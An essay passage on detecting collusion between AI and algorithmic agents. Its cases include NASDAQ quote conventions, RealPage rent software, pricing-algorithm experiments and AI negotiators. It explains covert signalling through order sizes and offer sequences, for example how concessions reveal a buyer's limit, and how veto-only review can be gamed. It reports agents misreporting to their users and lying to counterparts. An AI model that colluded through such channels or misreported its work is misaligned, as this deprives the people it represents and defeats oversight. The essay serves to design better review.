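The EU's equivalent is *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), known as RTS 6. It requires checks before an order goes out, alerts during trading and further controls afterwards. A firm must also have a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders. ESMA, the EU's financial markets regulator, adds that a single decision should be enough to do this. RTS 6 also requires the system to switch off a strategy after a set number of repeats, until a designated member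 of staff turns it on again.

These controls are meant for accidents like the one at Knight Capital, an American trading firm, in August 2012. Faulty software made more than four million trades in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders, and the firm lost over $460 million. A working limit on total exposure could have stopped most of that.

Suppose two firms' trading systems are colluding, and one of them sends an order for 300 shares at the current price. The order is small, the price is normal and the firm has plenty of capital, so it passes every check. If 64 different order sizes would all pass, the size of each order can carry 6 bits. At 100 orders a second, that is up to 600 bits a second, as much as the valley's planner could send in 300 nights. The practical rate would be much lower, because the other system would have to pick these orders out of an anonymous stream from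 many traders.

Even without collusion, checking orders one at a time can miss problems in their total. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, which lists what examiners found at American brokers, criticises firms that relied on several separate controls without considering them together.

The kill switch is a late veto, and someone needs a reason to use it. Heavy losses or a surge in orders would be a reason, but collusion that raises a firm's profits causes neither, and the firm may not want to stop it. Both commanders lose from collusion, so the valley is more like a market in which brokers or dealers act for customers.

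### The missing odd eighths

In the early 1990s, dealers on NASDAQ quoted most share prices in eighths of a dollar. Each dealer posted a bid, at which it would buy, and a higher ask, at which it would sell. The inside spread is the gap between the highest bid and the lowest ask across all dealers. A small investor who bought 1,000 shares and immediately sold them would lose $125 if the inside spread was an eighth of a dollar and $250 if it was a quarter.

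Christie and Schultz (1994) examined 100 actively traded NASDAQ stocks in *Why Do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?* In 70 of them, including Apple, dealers almost never quoted odd eighths such as 20⅛ or 20⅜. Without odd eighths, the inside spread could not fall below $0.25.

A customer who saw a quote of 20¼ had no reason to object to it. Half of all possible prices are even eighths, and a dealer who never used the others might like round numbers. It was suspicious that competing dealers all avoided the same prices in the same stocks, but only someone with many dealers' quotes could see that pattern.

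Christie and Schultz saw that odd eighths were missing but could not identify the rule behind it, because they had no data on each dealer's own spread. The SEC had that data and found that dealers expected any dealer whose own bid and ask were at least three-quarters of a dollar apart to quote only in even eighths. Before May 1994, quotes fit this rule in more than 80% of the domestic stocks on NASDAQ's main list and in at least 96 of the 100 most active. In about two-thirds of those 100 stocks, dealers' spreads were wide enough for the rule to exclude odd eighths, and dealers used odd eighths less than 1.6% of the time.

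The convention left very little room for a hidden message. When dealers use one of the two options only 1.6% of the time, the choice between odd and even has an entropy of about 0.12 bits, compared with 1 bit if they use both equally. An investigator looking for a code would have found these quotes more predictable than honest ones.

The investigators did find messages elsewhere. Traders phoned anyone who broke the convention, and sometimes refused to trade with them. The Department of Justice's *United States v. Alex. Brown & Sons, Inc., et al* (1996) quotes a recorded call in which one trader complained to another firm that someone there was "trading it in eighths and he's embarrassing your firm." So the collusion was not purely tacit. Still, after more than 225 depositions and about 4,500 hours of tapes, the Department found no evidence of an express agreement among all the dealers, and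 nobody who could say how the convention began. Traders had learned it from senior colleagues. One explained that everybody seemed to follow it because "most of the people were trained the same way." AI systems built on the same model could also come to share a convention this way.

### What the other evidence added

Dealers might have had an innocent reason to avoid odd eighths. Godek (1996), in *Why Nasdaq market makers avoid odd-eighth quotes*, attributed the pattern to preference trading, in which a broker sends orders to a favoured dealer regardless of who has the best quote. The dealer fills them at the best displayed price, so improving its own quote brings it little extra business. The SEC acknowledged that this price matching could weaken competition in this way.

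But the same dealers traded the same stocks on Instinet, a private system with anonymous quotes, and used odd and even eighths almost equally there. About 85% of their Instinet quotes were better than the best prices on NASDAQ. The SEC thought anonymity mattered less than the fact that Instinet prices did not affect the prices dealers had to offer the public. Either way, the stocks could not explain why odd eighths were missing on NASDAQ.

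The pattern also broke down too quickly to be a fixed feature of the market. Newspapers reported the research on 26 and 27 May 1994. Christie, Harris and Schultz (1994) found in *Why Did NASDAQ Market Makers Stop Avoiding Odd-Eighth Quotes?* that dealers in Amgen, Cisco and Microsoft sharply increased their use of odd eighths on 27 May, and that average inside spreads fell by nearly half. Dealers in Apple did the same on the next trading day.

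*Bid-ask spreads and the avoidance of odd-eighth quotes on Nasdaq* (Barclay, 1997) examined companies that moved their shares from Nasdaq to another exchange. After the move, spreads fell substantially more for stocks that dealers had quoted almost entirely in even eighths than for the rest. Barclay was a paid consultant to investors suing the dealers, but the comparison is sensible because it follows the same company from one market to another.

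All of this is strong evidence that the convention kept spreads wide. The legal findings were more limited. The Department called parallel pricing some, but not conclusive, evidence of an agreement, and also relied on the phone calls and refusals to trade. The 24 firms settled without admitting anything, and under the order's terms, parallel conduct alone cannot prove that a firm violated it.

The order also required each firm to record and listen to at least 3.5% of its traders' hours, up to 70 hours a week. Traders knew about the taping but not when it would happen. If 3.5% of hours are taped and improper calls happen at random times, there is about an even chance that a compliance officer hears at least one of 20 such calls. Taping would not catch two trading systems that coordinated only through prices.

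Someone also has to act on the pattern once it is visible. By 1990, the National Association of Securities Dealers, which was supposed to police NASDAQ, knew of facts pointing to the convention. The SEC found that it failed to investigate properly and that dealers had undue influence over it.

### When both customers lose

Some NASDAQ dealers worked together while acting for customers on opposite sides of a trade, much as colluding planners would act for opposing commanders. On 22 June 1994, three dealers passed 20,000 shares in a company called PXRE from one customer to another. They agreed to delay some of the public reports so that the buyer would not see the true sequence:

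| Trade | Price per share | Time of trade | Time of report |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seller to dealer 1 | $24 1/2 | about 12:15 | 12:25 |
| Dealer 1 to dealer 2 | $24 9/16 | about 12:18 | 12:28 |
| Dealer 2 to dealer 3 | $24 19/32 | about 12:23 | 1:26 |
| Dealer 3 to buyer | $24 11/16 | about 12:24 | 12:24 |

The buyer paid 3/16 of a dollar more per share than the seller received, or $3,750 in total. Dealers can fairly charge for finding the other party, so the difference doesn't prove that anyone cheated. But each customer knew only one price, and prompt reports would have let the buyer ask what the three dealers had done to earn the difference. Dealer 1 reported its purchase only ten seconds after dealer 3 reported its sale, and dealer 3 complained on tape that its customer might notice.

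Both customers could have refused a bad price, but they needed the record of the other trades to recognise one. A commander would similarly need the joint record. The dealers also relied on private phone calls, which rival planners may not have.

### Rents that people could refuse

Landlords set rents slowly enough for a person to review each one. RealPage sells software that recommends rents, and property managers can refuse its recommendations. The Department of Justice sued RealPage in 2024, alleging that the software used competing landlords' private data and helped keep rents high. Landlords stood to gain at tenants' expense, so this was not a case of AI systems acting against their owners' interests. The case better illustrates how a supplier might weaken a veto without removing it.

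According to the complaint, which the Department of Justice (2025) published in the Federal Register, RealPage made its recommendations quicker and easier to accept than to decline. It also encouraged landlords to switch on "auto-accept" for recommendations, and provided pricing advisers who acted as a check on property managers. A landlord that preferred its own advisers had to send them on a multi-day certification course, according to a summary of the amended complaint by the law firm Holland & Knight (2025).

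The Department of Justice alleges that Greystar gave its standard auto-accept settings to a competitor, Willow Bridge, and that landlords discussed acceptance rates in a RealPage user group. If two competitors use the same settings, staff at both companies will stop reviewing prices within the same range.

People disagree about how often landlords accepted the recommendations. Tenants began suing after a 2022 ProPublica investigation in which former RealPage employees said landlords adopted as many as 90% of them. According to Real Estate News (2025), RealPage responded to the government's lawsuit by saying that landlords accepted fewer than half and that the Department had acknowledged this. The two figures may measure different things, and neither is a court's finding.

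Even an agreed acceptance rate would not measure the software's influence. Suppose a manager would have charged $1,500 and the software recommends $1,600. If the manager refuses and charges $1,550, the log records a rejection, but half of the increase went through. If managers accepted 45% of such recommendations in full and went halfway on the rest, the average rent would rise by 0.45 × $100 + 0.55 × $50 = $72.50. The acceptance rate can also overstate the software's influence, since a manager who accepts 90% of recommendations might have chosen most of those rents anyway.

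Similarly, NASDAQ's large investors could bargain for better prices than the quotes on the screen, but the SEC noted that the bargaining often started from those quotes.

RealPage and the Department of Justice proposed a settlement in November 2025. Bisnow's *RealPage Strikes Landmark Deal With Federal Government To Settle Antitrust Claims* reports that landlords could still use auto-accept if they set its limits themselves, and that RealPage could not pressure them to follow its recommendations. Reed Smith's *Algorithmic pricing under pressure* adds that the software's guardrails would have to let prices fall as far as they let them rise. Private data used to train the models would have to be at least 12 months old, and a court-appointed monitor would check compliance. Baker McKenzie's *Department of Justice Reaches Proposed Settlement with RealPage* notes that the deal included no fine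 and no finding of wrongdoing. It also left in place separate lawsuits by state attorneys general and a class action in Tennessee.

The terms on auto-accept make it easier for a landlord to refuse a proposed rent, but a landlord can set wide limits once and never check again. The restriction on data may do more to prevent collusion, because it applies even when nobody reviews the rents.

### What freedom to refuse means in law

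In *Gibson v. Cendyn Group* (2025), a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of a suit by hotel guests against several hotels on the Las Vegas Strip and Cendyn, whose software recommended room rates to the hotels. The hotels were free to reject the recommendations, and the guests did not claim on appeal that the software shared one hotel's confidential data with another. The court held that the hotels' separate licences for the software did not restrain trade in hotel rooms. The guests had already dropped their argument that the hotels had conspired with each other.

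Hotels' freedom to refuse rates helped the defendants in the Cendyn case because the question was whether the licences restricted how hotels competed. The court didn't have to decide whether the software raised prices or how often staff refused a rate, and a hotel that was free to refuse could still accept nearly every rate.

Refusing a recommended price can also matter less when competitors have agreed on how to set prices. In a 2024 case about another supplier of rent software, Yardi, federal antitrust officials argued that an agreement on starting prices can be illegal even if each landlord later departs from them. A side that wants to know whether its own veto works should test it rather than rely on either legal argument. For a random sample of cases, it could have staff write down the price they would choose before they see the software's recommendation, then measure how far the final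 price moves from theirs towards the software's.

### High prices without messages

In the NASDAQ and RealPage cases, people talked to each other or shared data. Experiments with pricing algorithms remove both. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, had simple learning programs set prices for competing sellers. The programs saw only past prices and their own profits. They learned by trial and error, with no instruction to cooperate and no way to send a message. The measure of collusion was

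Δ = (π − πN) / (πM − πN),

where π is the average profit the programs reached, πN is the profit under ordinary competition, and πM is the profit if the sellers acted as a single monopoly. Two sellers reached a Δ of about 85% in the main setting. The figure fell to about 64% with three sellers and 56% with four.

The researchers then forced one program to cut its price for a single period. The other cut its own price in response, and both gradually returned to the high price. The programs had learned to retaliate, as in the theory of tacit collusion.

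These programs often needed hundreds of thousands of periods to settle. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithm Design, and Pricing*, showed that the result depends on how the program learns. Programs that also estimated what they would have earned at other prices ended up setting prices much closer to competitive levels. Abada and Lambin (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence: Can Seemingly Collusive Outcomes Be Avoided?*, argued that some high prices come from too little experimenting rather than a learned threat to retaliate.

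Language models don't need such long training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024, since revised), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer put GPT-4 agents into a similar market for 300 periods. Each agent saw the earlier prices and kept private notes. The researchers compared two sets of instructions, both of which asked for long-run profit. One added that the agent should not undermine profitability, and the other added that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales. Both sets led to prices above the competitive level, and prices were clearly higher under the first.

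In Fish and colleagues' experiment, the agents' notes showed concern about starting a price war, and the researchers found evidence that this concern helped keep prices up. An owner could read such notes in its own agent's logs. But the experiment used GPT-4, which is now several generations old, in a market with simple, stable demand, so newer models in real markets could be more or less likely to keep prices up.

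Evidence from real markets is more limited. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) studied German petrol stations. In places with two competing stations, profit margins rose only if both had adopted pricing software. The researchers had to infer from changes in pricing which stations used the software, and they could not observe how it worked.

*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) found similar results in a simulated financial market, where programs traded on private information about an asset's value. A trader who buys heavily on good news pushes the price up and reduces everyone's profit from that news, so the programs earn the most as a group if they all hold back.

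The programs learned to limit their trading in two ways. When there was little random trading, they treated an unusual price as a sign that another program had traded too much, and punished it by trading heavily themselves. They could not do this reliably when there was a lot of random trading, but an error in how they learned still led them to limit their trading.

To illustrate this error with invented numbers, suppose a bold trade earns 10 on average, but each result is either 30 higher or 30 lower, while a cautious trade always earns 8. A program that tries each once and then stops experimenting will lose 20 on the bold trade half the time and never try it again. If its rivals learn in the same way, they may all end up trading cautiously without any threat or understanding between them. More careful learning could remove this error, so it may be less common among well-designed trading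 systems. The traders studied, like the pricing programs, were also much simpler than real ones.

### Comparing prices with a benchmark

A reviewer looking for signals in these experiments would find none, because two sellers that charge the same high price every day send each other no information. The threat of retaliation may never appear in the record either, since it becomes visible only when a seller cuts its price. The partner-outsider test cannot be used, because it requires rewording a message and these programs send none.

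Comparing the price with a competitive benchmark looks more promising, because high prices cause the harm. In the main market that Calvano and colleagues used, a unit costs 1 to make, the competitive price is about 1.47 and the monopoly price is about 1.92. If both sellers charge 1.77, Δ is about 85%. A reviewer who knew the costs and the demand could see immediately that 1.77 was too high.

The calculation is sensitive to errors in the cost. In the same model, the competitive price would be 1.77 if a unit cost 1.34 instead of 1, so a reviewer who mistakenly put the cost at 1.34 would approve a price of 1.77.

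The benchmark must also come from a source the colluding systems can't influence. NASDAQ dealers generally thought they met their duty to a small customer by giving the best price on the screen. A customer who checked a trade against that price would have found nothing wrong, because the convention had already widened the spread. Trading on Instinet, and in the shares of companies that moved to another exchange, gave a better comparison. Simaan, Weaver and Whitcomb (2003) later found that dealers narrowed spreads more often when they could quote anonymously, which suggests that being visible to rivals had held them back.

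A reviewer who can set prices as well as refuse them could repeat the test in Calvano and colleagues' experiment by briefly cutting a price and watching how rivals respond. An honest competitor may also match a cut, so the reviewer would need to compare the response with what such a competitor would normally do. The test would miss the cautious traders in Dou and colleagues' noisy market, because they have no threat to carry out. A benchmark could still show that they were trading less than they would under competition.

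The northern commander could apply the Instinet comparison by asking the planner for patrols in a sector that southern sensors can't reach. If the planner is bold there but timid on similar ground where the enemy can watch, the difference needs explaining. But honest planners also take fewer risks when the enemy is watching, so the commander would need a second planner's proposals for both sectors to judge how much caution is normal.

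## Review of offers in negotiation

A person can review offers in a negotiation much more closely than orders on an exchange, because there are far fewer of them. In *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) ran 11,200 simulated negotiations between AI agents, and agents that could consult a user made only five offers on average. If two companies spread five offers over a week, a reviewer can spend an hour on each one and ask a colleague about it. The AI system's reasons are in plain language, and a manager who knows the business can usually tell whether they make sense. The reviewer can also edit an offer instead of vetoing it, since changing $115,000 to $112,000 takes no special skill. Any message sent with the offer can be cut or reworded too.

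All this should make review good at stopping harmful offers. It should be worse at stopping signals, because offers are supposed to send them, and a reviewer could not ban signalling without banning offers. Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) point out in *Choose Your Agent* that every proposal, acceptance and refusal in their trading game reveals something about what a player privately values.

The reviewer therefore has to separate what their side wants to tell the other party from what it doesn't. A small concession usually suggests that a buyer is close to their limit. The buyer may want the seller to believe this, even if it is untrue, so that meaning is authorised. But the size of the same concession can also reveal the buyer's real limit to the seller's AI system, and that meaning is unauthorised.

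### Three offers that give away a limit

Suppose a company wants to buy a used printing press and will pay up to $120,000. The reviewer tells the company's AI system to start at $100,000, raise the offer in smaller and smaller steps, and never go above the limit. Over three days the system proposes $100,000, $110,000 and $115,000. Each offer follows the instructions, and the reviewer approves it.

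The seller's AI system sees steps of 10 and 5 (in thousands). If every step is the same fraction of the one before, it can work out where the offers will end. Calling the last offer x₃, the first step a and the second step b, the end point is

L = x₃ + b² / (a − b).

Here that is 115 + 25/5 = 120, the buyer's limit. The buyer's system could have reached $115,000 in other ways:

| Offers, in thousands of dollars | Steps | Limit they imply |
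| --- | --- | --- |
| 100, 112, 115 | 12, 3 | 116 |
| 100, 110, 115 | 10, 5 | 120 |
| 100, 109, 115 | 9, 6 | 127 |

The reviewer would have approved any of these. But a seller who doesn't know the limit might accept $116,000 for fear of losing the sale, while one who knows it can hold out for almost $120,000.

An honest AI system could reveal the limit by accident, because going halfway to the limit each time is an obvious way to bargain and produces exactly these offers. The seller's system can't be sure it has inferred the right limit, though, because a buyer with a limit of $120,000 could offer $100,000, $112,000 and $115,000 to suggest a limit of $116,000.

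Before sending an offer, the reviewer could show the sequence of offers to someone who doesn't know the limit and ask them to guess the limit. If the guess is close, the reviewer can change the offer. With a third offer of $113,000, the formula gives about $114,300. This check would miss a code that depends on something only the two AI systems know. Replaying the negotiation with a different limit is also less informative than replaying a patrol decision with a different secret, because an honest negotiator's offers should depend on the limit.

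### Every offer or only the final agreement

A reviewer who approves only the final agreement might accept a price of $119,000 because it is within the limit. But the offers would have revealed the limit days earlier, and refusing the deal wouldn't undo that. Reviewing every offer gives the reviewer a chance to notice the pattern in time. They would have to look at the whole sequence, though, because checking each of the five offers separately against the $120,000 limit would achieve little more than a single check.

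The other side also sees when a reviewer refuses the final agreement, but not when the reviewer turns down a draft offer. A colluding system could bring back a deal at $123,000, which the reviewer refuses, and then one at $119,000, which the reviewer accepts. The seller's system could then estimate the reviewer's limit.

*Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam, 1988) studies negotiators who must have a deal ratified at home. Ratification is a yes-or-no decision, because any amendment reopens the talks. A government that would ratify many different deals is more likely to get one, but the other negotiator can also press it for more concessions. Each side therefore has good reason to hide which deals it would approve. The paper also describes a negotiator who submits a trial agreement for approval at home to prove that it will fail.

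Putnam also says that opposing negotiators are "often in collusion", because each wants the other to get the deal ratified. Before the 1978 Bonn summit, American negotiators occasionally invited their foreign counterparts to press the United States harder to cut its oil imports. Some American officials wanted a tougher energy policy, but the president's political aides and opponents in Congress were blocking it.

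Two AI systems could influence their reviewers in the same way. The seller's system might threaten to end the talks just before the buyer's reviewer decides, so that the reviewer is relieved to get a deal at $119,000. However, Putnam reports that everyone left Bonn happier than they arrived, although people have since debated whether the deal was wise. Evidence that negotiators helped each other doesn't show that the people they represented were worse off as a result.

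Someone who can only approve or reject deals also can't get one that the negotiator won't bring home. The negotiator can withhold a deal just as the proposer can in the referendum model. Putnam's example is Woodrow Wilson, who refused the reservations that would probably have got the Versailles Treaty through the Senate.

### Lawyers who cooperate across a dispute

Gilson and Mnookin's *Disputing Through Agents* (1994) examines the benefits and harms of cooperation between opposing agents. In its example, two people dispute $100, and each can either disclose all the relevant information or hide the damaging part. If both disclose everything, each gets $50. If both hide information, each spends $15 forcing the other to reveal some of it and ends up with $35. If only one hides it, that person gets $70 and the other gets $15. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both are likely to end up with $35.

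Lawyers can solve this problem if some of them have a reputation for cooperating that they would lose by hiding information. By hiring one, a client makes a promise to cooperate that the other client can believe. A client who finds that the other has hired a combative lawyer can switch lawyers early at little cost. When both hire cooperative lawyers, each client gains $15.

Lawyers who bill by the hour also earn more from a long dispute, and Gilson and Mnookin discuss the danger that opposing lawyers will implicitly conspire to prolong it. Clients rely mainly on their own lawyer to notice the other lawyer's misconduct, so if both lawyers collude, neither warns their client. A client who reviewed only the settlement would see an even split of $100 and might never learn that $15 of legal work was unnecessary.

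Gilson and Mnookin's evidence of cooperation comes from conversations with 20 Californian divorce lawyers and longer interviews with five. The cooperative ones said they exchanged documents informally with lawyers they trusted, and some turned away clients who wanted a fight. Gilson and Mnookin call this evidence only suggestive. It also comes from the lawyers, so it doesn't show how the clients fared.

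An AI system doesn't earn hourly fees, although a supplier that charges by use would earn more from a longer negotiation. A model could gain a reputation for cooperating, and before the talks began, each side could announce which model it was using. Gilson and Mnookin suggest that a company can guard against collusion by having its in-house lawyers watch its outside lawyers. The equivalent for AI negotiators would be a person, or a model from another maker, who reads the whole exchange but takes no part in it.

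### AI agents that bargain for people

In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, Claude agents represented both buyers and sellers in a week-long marketplace for the company's San Francisco staff. They closed 186 deals, and no human approved anything during the bargaining, according to VPNCentral's *Claude AI Agents Closed 186 Deals in Anthropic Marketplace Experiment*.

Pan and colleagues did include approval, but only of the final deal. One of the two parties had a user, played by another language model, who knew the party's private preferences and could answer the agent's questions. The user could not see what the two agents wrote to each other. The researchers compared this with negotiations in which neither party had a user:

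| User's role | Change in payout | Runs in which the agent misled or wrongly pressured the user |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gives only stock replies, such as "I'll leave it to you" | −0.3% | 8.6% |
| Gives real answers at the start, then stock replies | +7.0% | 8.8% |
| Gives real answers throughout | +13.7% | 14.3% |

A passive user gained nothing from being present, so the benefit seems to have come from what the user told the agent. A reviewer who approves every deal with a stock phrase probably adds no benefit either.

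The most common problem was misreporting, in which the agent's account of the negotiation was inaccurate or left out an important alternative. It happened in about 13% of runs with a fully involved user, ranging from 1.3% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 46% for Claude Haiku 4.5. These rates depend on the judgement of another language model. Agents that misreported did not get better deals, and Pan and colleagues regard misreporting as a failure rather than a tactic. It still matters for review because someone who reads only the agent's summary may approve a deal based on false information, so the reviewer should read the exchange itself.

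Zhu and colleagues came closer to testing a veto on every move. They had 243 people trade coloured chips in groups of three. An "Advisor" proposed moves that the player could accept, change or ignore, while a "Delegate" acted for the player with no veto. In earlier games without AI, groups had achieved 0.537 of the best possible gain. Access to the Delegate raised this by 0.084 and access to the Advisor by 0.006, but the Delegate's advantage was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

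People nevertheless preferred the Advisor, by 44% to 19%. Zhu and colleagues think players filtered out good proposals and went back to cautious trades. If so, a veto can make results worse when the AI system is honest. But players had 60 seconds a turn, and the AI used about ten of them, so a reviewer with a whole day might do better.

Some agents leak their price limits. In *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), sellers running on some small OpenAI models often revealed their lowest price early, against instructions. The AI buyers all opened at the seller's minimum of $225,000, while people opened near $230,000, the middle of the bargaining range. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) tests for leaks directly. In one item, the agent is selling a car for $15,000 with a secret minimum of $12,000, and the buyer asks for the lowest price it would take. This should catch an agent that states its minimum,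 but it could miss one that reveals it through concessions.

Other agents lie to their counterparts. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) found that agents with better information were systematically dishonest but didn't get better deals. One Claude Sonnet 4.6 seller, whose minimum price was $1.29, claimed that $1.95 was a fair price and only 1% above its cost.

### Telling poor bargaining from collusion

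The leaks in *LLM Rationalis?* look like poor bargaining. They hurt the seller and helped the buyer, with no sign that the seller's agent got anything in return. In a negotiation over price alone, whatever one side loses goes to the other. If both AI systems score well by closing deals, they could take turns conceding on price over a series of contracts, but each side's gains on some contracts would partly offset its losses on others.

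When a negotiation covers several issues, both sides can end up with a worse deal than they could have had. Suppose the buyer and seller of the press still have to settle the delivery date and the warranty. Getting its way on delivery is worth 8 points to the buyer and 2 to the seller, while getting its way on the warranty is worth 2 to the buyer and 8 to the seller. If they meet halfway on both, each side gets 5 points. If the buyer gets its way on delivery and the seller on the warranty, each gets 8. Two AI systems that prioritize quick agreement could meet halfway every time, and each reviewer would see a fair compromise.

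Reviewers may be especially bad at catching this. In Zhu and colleagues' comparison, the groups without AI limited their gains partly by favouring even swaps. Having a user made no significant difference to payouts in Pan and colleagues' two games about dividing several kinds of goods.

A poor deal doesn't prove collusion, because an honest but unimaginative AI system would also meet the other side halfway. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) compares agents' results with what game theory predicts for skilled bargainers. *TERMS-Bench* (2026) includes cases in which no price suits both parties, so an agent can't do well just by closing deals. Both approaches can show that an agent bargains badly, but not why.

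Comparing how often an agent leaks its limit to its partner and to outsiders, as in the simulated market, gives better evidence of why it leaks. A poor bargainer should leak to anyone, while a colluding agent has a reason to leak only to its partner. Suppose the buyer's agent leaks in 5% of negotiations with strangers and 30% of those with one particular seller's agent. If the company already knows the 5% figure, about ten negotiations with that seller give average odds of 20 to 1 that the difference is real. The agent may have an innocent reason to be open with a familiar supplier, so the company would also need to check whether the agent gets anything in return.

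### Fixed schedules, sealed offers and human drafting

The buyer can set the concessions before the negotiation starts. If someone who doesn't know the buyer's limit writes a schedule of $5,000 steps, the size of each step reveals nothing about that limit. The AI system can still reveal something by where it stops, since a buyer who stops at $115,000 probably has a limit below $120,000.

A buyer who follows the schedule can't respond to the seller. If the seller's minimum is $117,000 and the buyer's limit is $119,000, a deal at $118,000 would suit both, but the schedule jumps from $115,000 to $120,000 and misses it. Putnam quotes Schelling's warning that a negotiator who can't make concessions gains power but risks a stalemate. A seller who recognises the schedule can also wait for the next step. To make this harder, the buyer could pick one of several schedules at random, as with the patrol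 routes.

With sealed simultaneous offers, each side submits one figure, and they trade at the midpoint if the buyer's figure is at least as high as the seller's. The AI systems can't respond to each other's concessions because each makes only one offer. A message coded in the digits of an offer arrives too late to affect that deal, though it could affect the next one.

Chatterjee and Samuelson analysed sealed offers in 1983, in work that *TERMS-Bench* cites. Suppose the buyer's limit v and the seller's minimum c are each equally likely to fall anywhere in a range from 0 to 1. In one equilibrium, the buyer offers 2v/3 + 1/12 and the seller asks for 2c/3 + 1/4. They trade only when

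v − c ≥ 1/4.

If the range is $100,000 wide, the two sides reach a deal only when the buyer's limit exceeds the seller's minimum by at least $25,000. They miss 44% of the deals that would have benefited both, but only about 16% of the total gain, because the missed deals are the least valuable. With a single sealed price, they also can't trade delivery terms for warranty terms.

A person could instead write the decisive offers and leave the research to the AI system. For the press, these include the second and third offers. If the seller's system assumes that each new offer goes halfway to the buyer's limit, it can calculate that limit from the first two. Offers of 100 and 110 would give a limit of 2 × 110 − 100 = 120. Like the staff officer who drafts a route, the person should choose a figure before seeing the system's suggestion.

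When people draft the offers, they can still respond freely, but they work more slowly and handle fewer negotiations. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* notes that automation lets firms bargain with suppliers they couldn't afford to deal with one by one. A company could have people write the offers for its few largest contracts and use fixed schedules for the many small ones, where losing an occasional deal costs little.
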